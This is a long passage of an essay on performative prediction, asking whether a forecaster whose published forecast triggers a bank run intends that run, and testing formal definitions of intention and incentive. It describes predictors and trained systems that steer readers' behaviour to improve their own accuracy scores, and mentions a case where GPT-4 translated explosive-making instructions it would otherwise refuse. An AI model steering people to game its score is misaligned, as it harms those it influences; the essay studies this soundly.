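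The rule also does not make the forecaster indifferent to what happens. In the bank example, a forecaster graded with K = 100 would publish about 0.915 and bring about a run with probability 0.909. It would be almost perfectly honest, but would prefer a run far more strongly than it did under the quadratic rule. I think this is the most instructive of their results for the question about aims, because it shows that we can remove nearly all of the lying without stopping the forecaster from steering the outcome.

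With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper scoring rule can bring the error in a forecaster's reports arbitrarily close to zero for a given strength of influence. When the influence is small, the error we have to tolerate grows at least in proportion to it. Some error remains because the forecaster can shift probability between the outcomes in many directions, and in at least one of them a false report always scores better than an honest one.

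A forecaster can also influence people's choices with a false forecast that nobody ever tests. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict and so announces a terrible jam there. Drivers take Route B, where the forecast is correct, and the false forecast for Route A is never tested because no one drives there. In a numerical version, a client chooses between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25. An honest forecaster sends the client to the first action and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster that gives the first action only a 0.2 chance sends the client to the second and has an expected error of about 0.19. Its forecast for the second action is accurate and its false forecast for the first is never tested, but the client has taken the worse action.

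### Calibrated forecasts and poor equilibria

Perdomo shows that a stable forecast can be about as inaccurate as any forecast in its situation could be, even though stability has so far looked like the honest alternative to steering. His method for matching outcomes on average also produces stable forecasts, so it can have the same problem.

In his example, an event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it when the forecast is higher. Tossing a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number slightly above it again gives forecasts that are right on average but uninformative, with an average squared error of about 0.25. A forecaster that always said 0, or always said 1, would have an average squared error of only 0.01, because the event would nearly always turn out as predicted.

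Suppose the forecaster is repeatedly retrained on its latest results. It first gives the event a probability of 1, and the event happens 99 times in 100. It lowers its forecast to 0.99, the frequency falls to 0.98, and it revises again. Each revision fits the latest results better but makes the event harder to predict. After about fifty revisions, the forecast alternates between 0.5 and 0.51, and the error is about twenty-five times larger than at the start.

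Perdomo's conclusion that a good predictor must also influence outcomes follows if "good" means having a small error, but a small error may not help anyone. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) separates accuracy from usefulness by comparing two ways of grading a predictor. One is the squared error. The other is 1 − y, where y is 1 if a desired outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the forecast isn't part of the formula. The paper's example is a school system that predicts which students will fail to graduate so that it can help them. If the help works, the predictions look wrong even though the school system got the outcome it wanted.

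They call the second goal steering, but use the word differently from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. The school wants to move students towards graduating because graduating is good for them. A predictor that steers for accuracy moves people to wherever they are easiest to predict, so it would gain as much from a student certain to drop out as from one certain to graduate. In the bank example, a newspaper that aimed only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer publishing 0.1 or 0.9.

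### Does performativity erase the distinction?

One could argue that the line between intended and foreseen effects disappears when a forecast is public. The forecast changes what its readers do, its score depends on what they do, and the score is a single number that doesn't show how the forecaster got it. On this view, anyone who wants a good score also wants whatever reactions produce one, so those reactions are intended rather than side effects.

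This argument fails, because two forecasters with the same influence can respond to it differently. One retrains, and the other maximises its expected score. Both affect depositors, and both do better when depositors are easy to predict. But the retraining forecaster asks which forecast fits what depositors did, while the score-maximising forecaster asks which forecast would make depositors do what suits it. We have already seen the results in three cases:

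| Case | Retraining | Maximising the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, starting from 0.9 | Stays at 0.9 | Moves to 1 |
| Biased coin | Settles at 0.7 | Publishes 0.8 |
| Social distancing | Switches between 0 and 1 | Publishes 0.5 |

No forecast is correct in the last entry's example, so the score-maximising forecaster looks for the one with the smallest error. Exactly one half is the highest forecast on which policy makers won't act. It makes many cases certain and earns 0.5. The smallest forecast that would trigger distancing earns only slightly less, but the forecaster still chooses one half and lets the outbreak happen.

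So performativity doesn't erase the distinction. It does make the distinction harder to apply, because learning and steering match foreseeing and intending only roughly.

A forecaster can gain by steering without trying to. Suppose the retraining forecaster starts at 0.7. Its next forecasts are about 0.718 and 0.738, and after ten revisions it has reached 0.88 on its way towards 0.9. Over the whole move, its expected score rises from 0.594 to 0.82. If depositors had kept behaving as they did when it published 0.7, moving to 0.9 would have lowered its score by 0.066. Steering added 0.291, more than the whole improvement, yet at every step the forecaster only fitted its forecast to the latest results. In Perdomo's example, the same procedure steers towards greater error. Retraining continues in the same way whether its influence helps or hurts, which is how we should expect an agent to treat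 a side effect. The terror bomber, by contrast, would change his plan if the bombs stopped killing anyone.

Conversely, the formula can show zero steering by a forecaster that chose its forecast for its influence. The formula measures steering relative to an old forecast. Compared with an old forecast of 0.6, a forecast of 0.9 loses 0.18 on fit and gains 0.48 by steering. Compared with an old forecast of 0.9, it gains nothing by steering, because the forecast hasn't changed. The formula would therefore show no steering by a newspaper that chose 0.9 for the panic it predictably causes and then printed it every week for years.

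A stable forecast doesn't have to come from retraining either. The aware forecaster publishes only what it has checked would come true, so its forecast is a fixed point and therefore stable, yet it uses its readers' withdrawals as a means. Stability depends only on how a forecast relates to its results, so we can't infer from it how the forecaster found the forecast.

Maximising the score doesn't require thinking about readers either. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a predictor that tries forecasts at random, learns the average score for each, and then sticks with the best one. In the bank example, it would settle on a forecast of 1. It might contain no model of depositors, in which case it can hardly intend their withdrawals, even though it publishes 1 only because they withdraw. A formal definition of intention may or may not count this predictor as intending them.

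### Two forecasters that publish 0.9

All these comparisons assume that the forecasters visibly diverge, but sometimes they don't. Suppose the newspaper's house style forbids forecasts below 0.1 or above 0.9 because nobody should sound certain about a bank. The score-maximising forecaster can no longer publish 1. Its best remaining choices, 0.1 and 0.9, score equally well. Suppose it picks 0.9. The retraining forecaster, which started at 0.7, has also reached 0.9.

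Both forecasters now publish 0.9 every week, and bank runs follow nine times in ten. Their forecasts are correct, their scores are equal, and they affect depositors in the same way. A longer record wouldn't distinguish them, since it would contain only more forecasts of 0.9 and more results that fit them. This complements the point that Kehrenberg and colleagues make about checking. The record is enough to establish that 0.9 is stable, but the forecasters differ in how they would respond to possibilities that it doesn't cover.

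To tell the two forecasters apart, we have to change their situation. If the editor drops the upper limit, the score-maximising forecaster moves to 1 and the retraining forecaster stays where it is. A subtler test is to keep the limits and change how depositors would react to a forecast that nobody is publishing. Suppose they become calmer about low forecasts, so that 0.1 would now lead to a run with probability 0.07, while 0.9 still leads to one with probability 0.9. Publishing 0.1 would then give an expected score of 0.868. A score-maximising forecaster that has this information switches to 0.1. The retraining forecaster continues to publish 0.9, because the results it is trained on haven't changed.

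The same experiment would be a poor guide to the aware forecaster. If its initial guess is 0.9, it publishes 0.9 after checking that it would come true, however calmly depositors would now react to 0.1. In both experiments it does what the retraining forecaster does. The two behave differently only if the reaction to 0.9 itself is about to change and someone warns them. The aware forecaster then revises its forecast before publishing, while the retraining forecaster publishes 0.9 once more and corrects it when the results come in. That difference would show which forecaster takes its readers' reactions into account in advance, but not whether doing so amounts to aiming at those reactions, because a forecaster that had no interest in its own accuracy and only wanted to give readers a number they could rely on would revise its forecast too.

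## What formal definitions of intention say about the predictor

Changing a forecaster's situation shows which facts it takes into account. To infer its aims from this, we need a definition of intention that we can apply without looking into its mind. Computer scientists have proposed several but haven't agreed on one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) mentions that a well-known textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown calls the attempt to define intention "the road to hell". Two of the more promising proposals start with a diagram of the agent's decision problem.

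### The predictor's diagram

In a causal influence diagram, one node stands for the agent's decision, another for its score, and the others for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The newspaper's diagram has two routes from the forecast to the score:

- forecast → readers' reactions → run → score
- forecast → score

The direct arrow is there because the score compares the forecast with what happened, so whether a run is good or bad for the forecaster depends on what it published. Learning works through the direct arrow, and steering works through the longer route.

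Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew almost the same diagram for a question-answering system, with a single node for the state of the world in place of reactions and run. They worried that a respected system might scare off a company's investors by predicting that it will go bankrupt within a week. They also described a remedy proposed by Armstrong, in which a coin toss decides whether people read the answer. If they do, the system gets no reward, however accurate the answer was. If nobody reads it, a machine rewards the system for accuracy. The first case removes the arrows into the score, and the second removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so the system never has both the incentive and the ability to influence events. To copy this, a newspaper would have to pay its forecaster only for forecasts that it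 never prints.

### When the score depends on the readers

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive by imagining that the agent could choose how its decision influences one variable separately from the decision's other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if this choice would change the expected score of every optimal policy.

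In the hypothetical bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the best forecast under the quadratic rule is 1, with an expected score of 0.892. Suppose the forecaster is still graded on a forecast of 1, but depositors react as if they had read 0.1. The probability of a run then drops to 0.1, and the expected score drops to −0.8. The forecaster therefore has a control incentive on its readers' reactions and on the run. Under the quadratic rule, such an incentive is absent only if forecasts never change the probability of a run, or if one of the best forecasts is one half, which earns 0.5 whatever happens.

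A control incentive on a variable is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the score. The savings that depositors lose after the run are not on any such path, so the forecaster would have no control incentive on them even if every optimal forecast wiped them out. In Everitt and colleagues' main example, a system picks posts to maximise a user's clicks. Since posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences.

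The incentive is a feature of the decision problem, though, not of the forecaster. The retraining forecaster, which only fits its forecasts to past results, faces the same incentive as the forecaster that maximises its score. The diagram shows that readers' reactions could serve as a means, but not that a particular forecaster uses them as one.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would rather leave the garage standing, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he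 would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

They refine this in two ways. First, they allow several outcomes to be intended together. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and get a tax deduction, when none of these would be enough alone. They look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good as giving, and count everything in that set as intended. The donor also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but that isn't in the set because guaranteeing it adds nothing. Second, they allow an outcome to be guaranteed for only some of the ways chance could turn out, and for no more of them than necessary.

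The idea of a guarantee comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Its definition guarantees a whole variable, such as whether a patient survives, and the agent intends the best value of that variable that the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object with the case of a recommender system that earns points when a user keeps watching. The best outcome for the system is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the system cannot influence. On the earlier definition, the system intends the viewing that happens while the user is asleep but not the viewing that its recommendations cause. Ward and colleagues avoid both mistakes by guaranteeing outcomes case by case. They prove that, on their definition, an agent can intend to cause an outcome only if its decision actually causes that outcome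 in its own model of the world.

### Applying the guarantee to a forecast

Ward and colleagues do not discuss forecasters scored for accuracy, so this derivation is the reference's own. It assumes a yes-or-no event, a strictly proper scoring rule and a single random draw that decides the event. We can picture the draw as picking one ticket from a box of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000, though finer probabilities need more tickets. If the newspaper publishes p, a run happens when the number drawn is no higher than 1,000 × f(p). We may guarantee the readers' reactions or the event, but not the score, because every forecast would then be equally good. The reactions affect the score only through the event, so guaranteeing either has the same effect, and the forecaster intends both or neither.

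Suppose first that the published forecast p is a fixed point, so f(p) = p. If the event is guaranteed to turn out, on every ticket, as it would have under p, then any rival forecast r has an expected score of S(r, p). This is lower than S(p, p) because the scoring rule is strictly proper, so a full guarantee never makes a rival as good as p.

Guaranteeing the event on only some tickets gives it a probability between f(r) and f(p). The rival's expected score is linear in that probability, so it lies between the scores with no guarantee and with a full one. Since the full guarantee isn't enough, a partial one can be enough only if the rival was already at least as good with no guarantee. In that case the guarantee was unnecessary, and the rule about smallest sets excludes the event. So a forecaster that publishes a fixed point does not intend the event.

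In the bank example, a forecaster that publishes 0.9 could raise its score by publishing 1 instead, but only because that would alarm more depositors. If depositors were guaranteed to behave as they do after reading 0.9, a forecast of 1 would score lower.

Now suppose that p is the only best forecast and is not a fixed point. Let the rival be f(p), the probability that p brings about. If we guarantee the event as it would have turned out under p, the rival is the correct probability and scores S(f(p), f(p)), which is higher than p's score, S(p, f(p)). Without a guarantee, every rival scores less than p, because p is the only best forecast. So this guarantee is enough for a rival to match or beat p, and some guarantee is necessary. Since there are finitely many tickets, we can drop unneeded ones from the guarantee until only needed ones are left. On those tickets, the forecaster intends the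 event to turn out as it does.

The bank's best forecast, 1, leads to a run with probability 0.946 and scores 0.892. If that probability were guaranteed, the forecaster would score higher by publishing 0.946 (about 0.898) or even 0.9 (0.8936). So the forecaster intends a run, at least on some tickets.

If 0.9 is the only rival, we can work out which runs the forecaster intends. Both forecasts lead to a run on tickets 1 to 900, but only a forecast of 1 leads to a run on tickets 901 to 946. Without guaranteed runs, 0.9 scores 0.82. Each extra ticket on which we guarantee a run adds 0.0016, so it takes 45 of those 46 tickets, in any combination, to reach 0.892, the score for a forecast of 1. The forecaster therefore intends a run on each of the 46 tickets and on no others. Adding 0.1 as a rival would not change the result for ticket 500, for example. Publishing 0.1 would have prevented a run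 there, but guaranteeing that run only makes a forecast of 0.1 score worse.

Under the older definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the forecaster intends to bring about a run, because a run is the best result for anyone who has forecast one with certainty. The newer definition is better at excluding outcomes an agent can't influence, but here it also excludes most of the runs that a different forecast would have prevented.

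If there is a single best forecast, the forecaster publishes it, and the accurate figure is among the rivals, then the forecaster intends the outcome exactly when the forecast is inaccurate. In effect, the definition is a test of honesty. The aware forecaster, which publishes only what it has checked would come true, never intends a run. Nor does the score-maximising forecaster whose house style caps its forecasts at 0.9. But on some tickets, the forecaster that misses by less than one percentage point under the very steep scoring rule does intend one. It is hard to believe that such a small error separates using depositors from merely foreseeing what they will do.

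### A forecast that makes the run certain

The difficulty is clearest when a forecast guarantees its own truth. Suppose depositors are slightly more nervous, so that a forecast of 1 makes a run certain, but they otherwise react as before. The forecaster compares every possible forecast, sees that only 1 will earn the maximum score of 1, and publishes it. This steering is clearly deliberate, and the control incentive is present, because if we graded a forecast of 1 while depositors reacted as if they had read 0.1, the score would drop from 1 to −0.8.

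But a forecast of 1 is now a fixed point, so the forecaster does not intend the run under Ward and colleagues' definition. If we guarantee the run, a forecast of 1 scores higher than any alternative. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.98, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5. Allowing the forecaster to publish nothing doesn't change this result, because it would then score nothing even with the run guaranteed.

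Ward and colleagues' definition also implies, for the same reason, that the selective forecaster doesn't intend the run. The forecaster's only alternative to "run" is "no run", which would be a terrible forecast if the run were guaranteed. The informal counterfactual test gave the opposite result because it supposes that readers don't react to the forecast, in which case "run" is a terrible forecast too. The forecaster benefits from a run only if it has forecast one. Removing either the run or the forecast would show this, but the definition removes the forecast and keeps the run.

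This is a formal version of the closeness problem. Under the quadratic rule, the score is 1 − 2d², where d is the distance between the forecast and the event, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. If we add a node for d to the diagram, just before the score, and guarantee that d is 0, so that the forecast matches the event, every rival forecast does as well as a forecast of 1. The forecaster therefore intends the match. We could defend it as the potholers defended themselves, by admitting that it intended the match and denying that it intended the run.

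Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found that their results depend on which variables the model includes. In the Loop Case, if the trolley's hitting the man and the man's death are separate variables, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if a single variable stands for both, the bystander intends the death. They think the second model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. We can't use a single variable for the run and the match in the forecaster's case, because the forecaster can consider publishing a different forecast, which a run would not match. But once it has chosen "run", only a run can produce a match, so it intends the run if it intends the match, just as the buyer who already owns the right glove and intends to have a pair intends to get the left one.

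A recent logic of intention supports this. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that we can intend one thing without intending another that we know to be equivalent. In their example, a citizen intends to pay her taxes in a country whose monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies. Her taxes are paid exactly when her money goes on ceremonies, but she need not intend the ceremonies. Khaitovich and Özgün explain such cases by a lack of control, since the citizen can't stop the monarch from spending the money. They hold that intention should carry over when the agent controls both things and understands how they are connected. Unlike the citizen, the forecaster controls whether there is a run, and it knows that its forecast of 1 will be true only if there is one. By that rule, once it has settled on 1, it can't intend the forecast to be true without also intending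 the run.

### Removing the readers

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes a program that checks whether an action satisfies the doctrine, which requires a definition of when one effect is a means to another. Roughly, the first effect is a means to the second if the second comes later and would not follow without the people and things involved in the first. The program allowed switching a trolley to a side track, because the two people on the main track would survive even if nobody were standing on the side track. It rejected pushing a man in front of the trolley, because the trolley would not stop without him.

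This test gives the right answer for the nervous bank, unlike the previous one. Without the readers, there is no run and the editor marks the forecast wrong on Friday, so the readers' alarm was a means to the score. At the doomed bank, the alarm was a side effect, because the large companies withdraw their deposits with or without the readers.

The test applies only if the second effect comes after the first, but the run makes the forecast true at the moment it happens. We therefore have to treat the editor's mark on Friday as the forecaster's goal, although a forecaster might care about being right rather than about the mark.

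The result can also depend on how an effect is worded. "The readers are alarmed" mentions only the readers, but "the readers have withdrawn their money from the bank" also mentions the bank, so we would have to remove both to test it. Without the bank, the companies can't empty it, so the test classifies the readers' withdrawals as a means even at the doomed bank. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge a similar problem with someone who breaks a window with a bat. If we remove everything involved in hitting the window, we also remove the window.

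*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) defines a cause more carefully, by leaving everyone in place and switching off a single effect. With the withdrawals switched off, the doomed bank and the bank with the spare rumour still fail, but the nervous bank survives. This approach avoids the problem with wording, but it shows only what caused what, and the unaware forecaster's success depended on its readers just as much as the selective forecaster's did.

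| Forecast | Control incentive on the run | Forecaster intends the run (Ward and colleagues) | Readers' alarm is a means (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Run", at the doomed bank | No | No | No |
| 0.9, at the original hypothetical bank | Yes | No | No answer |
| 1, at the original hypothetical bank | Yes | Yes, on some tickets | No answer |
| 1, at the nervous bank | Yes | No | Yes |

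Two answers are missing because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have no way to handle uncertainty. None of the three columns matches what we would say about the forecaster if we knew how it made its choice. The control incentive comes closest for a forecaster that maximises its score, but it would also attribute intent to one that had never thought about its readers.

### What these definitions assume about the forecaster

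Ward and colleagues assume an agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever it expects to score best. Since we can rarely inspect such a model, they also offer a behavioural version of their definition, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They prove the two versions agree if the agent would respond optimally to any such guarantee and chooses its action over the alternative only when that action scores strictly better.

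At the original hypothetical bank, we could fix the probability of a run at 0.946 whatever the newspaper prints. The score-maximising forecaster would then publish 0.946 instead of 1, which is evidence that it had been publishing 1 to bring about the run. But if we fix the probability at 0.9, both forecasters that publish 0.9 would still do so. Changing how depositors would react to a forecast of 0.1 did distinguish between those two, so guaranteeing the outcome reveals less here than that experiment did.

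It can also be hard to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made the model recognise what it was translating, or give more weight to avoiding harm. The refusal therefore doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, as a naive reading would conclude. Telling a forecaster that a bank run is certain might similarly change its other beliefs about the bank.

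An outside observer also has to know how readers would respond to forecasts that nobody has published. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that past records are generally not enough if the forecaster always computes its forecast in the same way from the same facts. A high forecast then always comes with bad news about the bank, and we can't tell which one frightened the depositors. Some randomness in the forecasts can separate the two effects.

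Govindarajulu and Bringsjord doubt that we could infer an agent's intentions from its goals even with all this information. They imagine two self-driving cars with the same utility function, each of which has to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it whenever it can. A defender of the other approach would reply that the two utility functions must differ, because the second car gets something from the dog's death that the first doesn't. That seems right if "utility" covers everything the car is after. It is less clear if "utility" means only a score that designers assign, such as a forecaster's accuracy score.

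The predictor that arrived at 1 by trial and error is harder to classify, because it may have no model of depositors. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers Duff's definition, under which someone acts with an intention if they want a result, believe that the act might produce it, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, so a system that learns by trial and error might qualify, though the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

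The behavioural version gives different answers depending on whether the predictor can still learn. If we fix the probability of a run at 0.946 and let the predictor keep experimenting, it will find that 0.946 now scores better than 1 and switch, so it counts as having intended the run. If its designers stopped it from learning once it had settled on 1, it will keep publishing 1 and count as not having intended the run. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) suggests looking at the design instead, and treating an outcome as intentional if the system has its structure in order to cause that outcome. The designers of the newspaper's system built it to be accurate and may never have thought about bank runs, so by that standard the run was not intentional, even though the system learned to publish 1 only because of how depositors responded when it tried 1.

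## When training, not choice, makes the effect serve accuracy

The predictor that arrived at a forecast of 1 by trial and error may have no model of depositors, even though their alarm made that forecast score well.

This can happen whenever operators keep updating a system on the results of its own published forecasts, a cycle that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes. At the newspaper, the system issues a forecast each Monday, depositors read it and decide what to do with their savings, an editor scores the forecast on Friday, and a program adjusts the system over the weekend according to the score. The system that issues the next forecast is slightly different, partly because of what depositors did.

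Depositors' reactions can contribute to accuracy at three points in this cycle. The system may work out how depositors will respond and choose its forecast accordingly, as the selective forecaster does. The weekend adjustment may strengthen whatever led to a high score, even if the system has no model of depositors. Or the newspaper's managers may run several systems and keep the one with the best record.

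Suppose the managers try two systems for a year at similar banks. One always publishes 0.6, the other always publishes 0.9, and neither learns. If depositors react as they do at Oesterheld and colleagues' hypothetical bank, both forecasts are correct, but 0.6 earns an average score of 0.52 and 0.9 earns 0.82, so the managers keep the second system. Now suppose the chance of a run is 0.1 when nobody publishes a forecast, and the managers had compared the systems in private. The first system would have averaged 0.32 and the second −0.46, so the managers would have kept the first. The newspaper therefore uses the second system because of how readers reacted to the forecasts, although the managers looked only at the scores.

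Managers would find this hard to notice. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper about prediction markets, points out that political donors and journalists respond to polls, debates and news stories as well as to market prices. Isolating the effect of the prices would take a natural experiment or statistical methods that researchers don't yet have.

### The Predict-O-Matic debate

In October 2019, the AI researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a machine that can predict anything. An intern worries that if the machine predicts stocks will rise, they will rise. Any of several answers would then come true if given, and the machine would somehow have to select one. The other characters disagree about whether its training would lead it to exploit this.

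Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default it wouldn't, because ordinary learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a box on someone's desk that makes forecasts, but the machine would give that box no special treatment. Maxwell contrasted it with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realises that publishing this prediction would make investors sell, so he drops it and looks for one that would still be true after publication. Only the aware forecaster, not the retraining one, performs this extra check. Maxwell saw no reason to expect the check unless someone had built it in.

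Lukas Finnveden answered in the comments that training could teach a system to search for self-fulfilling answers. If the operators release forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and adjust the system according to its errors, a model that happened to search for such answers would make fewer errors than one that didn't. Training would therefore tend to keep it. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the consequences of its actions, and that the post was about systems trained on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes. Finnveden agreed that a system trained that way and then frozen probably wouldn't look for self-fulfilling answers. They disagreed largely about the training procedure, which the newspaper can choose.

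Training on past data is not a complete safeguard, though. In a later post about AI systems that only answer questions, Rubi and Johannes note that historical records contain no cases in which the system's own forecast affected the outcome. Once people read its forecasts, the system might predict what will happen given its influence or what would have happened without it, because both approaches fit the old data equally well.

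Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, described a predictor that drifts towards a self-fulfilling answer without searching for one. In each round it predicts one of two outcomes, A or B, and it predicts each about as often as that outcome has occurred in the past. It assumes that its predictions don't affect the outcome. In fact, A follows a prediction of A 99% of the time, and B always follows a prediction of B. Because A happens slightly less often than predicted, the predictor gradually predicts A less often, until it always predicts B.

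The drift doesn't always reach the most accurate way of forecasting. At the hypothetical bank, a flat forecast of "run" comes true 94.6% of the time and "no run" 91.9%. Kosoy's predictor would settle on saying "run" in 60% of weeks, because runs would then happen in 60% of weeks. It would be right about 93.5% of the time, whereas a predictor that maximised its accuracy would always say "run" and be right 94.6% of the time.

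Demski added a case in which the optimising is spread over a machine and its user. The user often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do whatever it says. Hearing the predictions makes the user's behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns the regularities, especially from the predictions that worked best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski argued that the pair effectively carries out an optimisation that finds a self-fulfilling prediction, although neither searches for one. The retraining forecaster and its depositors do the same when they climb from 0.7 to 0.9.

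Maxwell conceded a month later, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, that a predictor with no knowledge of itself could still reach a self-fulfilling answer. It might believe that some other forecaster is always right, and revise its account of the future until that forecaster's prediction and the outcome agree. Or its users might ask the same question repeatedly, with each answer accounting for how people responded to the last, until the answer stopped changing.

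### Evidence from trained systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how much the training procedure matters. In their simplest experiment, a program predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so its best forecast for both is 0. But if it gives a worse forecast for the second number, one above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round and so easier to predict.

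When Krueger and colleagues trained the program by ordinary gradient descent, it almost never exploited this. Gradient descent calculates how a slightly different forecast would have changed the error if the outcome had stayed the same, so it doesn't account for the forecast's effect on later outcomes. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often began to forecast more than 0.5. Copies that happened to make high forecasts faced easier rounds, so they had smaller errors and were kept. The measure of error hadn't changed, and each copy still adjusted only to its latest error.

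Training can also produce this effect without selection among copies. In a second experiment, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lowers its current reward but raises its reward in the next round. A program that learns only from its current reward should stop cooperating. But with Q-learning, a standard method that involves no population, the program cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. The program usually repeats its last move, so it tends to be cooperating when it receives the benefit of having cooperated before, and Q-learning wrongly credits that benefit to the current move.

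Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles users will click. The articles it shows affect users' interests and whether they keep using the service. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner and changed users' interests more, although the extra change appeared only in systems more than 60% accurate.

The remedy was to rotate the programs among copies of the environment, so that when one program made the next round easier, another program benefited. In the first two experiments, this reduced the behaviour nearly to the level seen without population-based training, which is good evidence that the easier rounds had been sustaining it. The remedy failed in the news simulation.

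These were small systems in environments built to make influence possible, so we can't tell from the results how often current forecasting systems behave this way. The results do show that selection can produce steering, and the selection need not be an engineer's deliberate choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists economic competition as another source of such pressure. Clients who drop forecasting firms with poor records would have much the same effect as the newspaper's managers.

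### Is being selected for an effect enough?

Krueger and colleagues say that designers specify an end, such as accuracy, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means by which the program achieves it. In this sense, changing the next round is a means of keeping the error small. But double effect concerns effects that an agent aims at. The program in the first experiment consists of two adjustable numbers, its forecasts. It can't store a belief about the next round, so it can't be aiming to make that round easier.

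A moth's colouring hides it from birds, and moths have that colouring because it hid their ancestors, but no moth intends to be hidden. The effect explains why the colouring exists, just as readers' alarm can explain why a system publishes 1.

This explanation arguably has most of what we look for in an intention, since the high forecasts appear because of their effect and largely disappear when the effect stops benefiting the program that makes them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that we can recognise intention in behaviour when an agent reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. A two-number program from Krueger and colleagues' experiment can come close to meeting this test if we watch it only after training. Such behaviour is therefore evidence that something optimised for the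 outcome, but that may have been the training process, which has no beliefs and isn't an agent.

So being selected for an effect is not enough to make the effect a means, but it can become one if the managers understand what is happening. If they know that the system publishing 0.9 wins because it alarms depositors, and they keep it for its score, they are using depositors' alarm as a means to accuracy. If they don't know this, they are in the same position as the unaware forecaster.

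Selection can also produce a system that has aims. Finnveden worried that training would keep models that search for self-fulfilling answers, and a model that searches by predicting how readers will respond resembles the selective forecaster. The habit's origin in training would not excuse it, just as the evolutionary origin of the ability to plan does not excuse a burglar.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

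If readers' reactions are what makes a forecast pay, then cutting the connection between the reactions and the score should change the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, do this with the remedy already described, in which the system earns a reward only on the rare occasions when chance hides its answer from everyone. Let h be the probability that the newspaper hides a forecast, and let q be the probability of a run when it does. The expected score of a forecast p is then

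h × S(p, q).

Since nobody reads a hidden forecast, q doesn't depend on p, so a strictly proper scoring rule makes it best to report q.

At the doomed bank, hiding the forecast changes nothing, which confirms that readers weren't needed. At the hypothetical bank, if q is 0.1, hiding the forecast moves the score-maximising forecaster from 1 to 0.1. This doesn't show that it had been aiming at readers' reactions, because hiding forecasts changes what a forecaster can learn as well as what it can gain. The retraining forecaster would also move, from 0.9 to 0.1, once all its results came from weeks when nobody had read its forecast.

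Training only on hidden predictions also changes what a network learns to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would otherwise make 6, it predicted 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. The correct public forecast would have been 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

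Sometimes people want the answer to the changed question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants warnings that turn out false because people acted on them. It proposes a variant that hides the prediction only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

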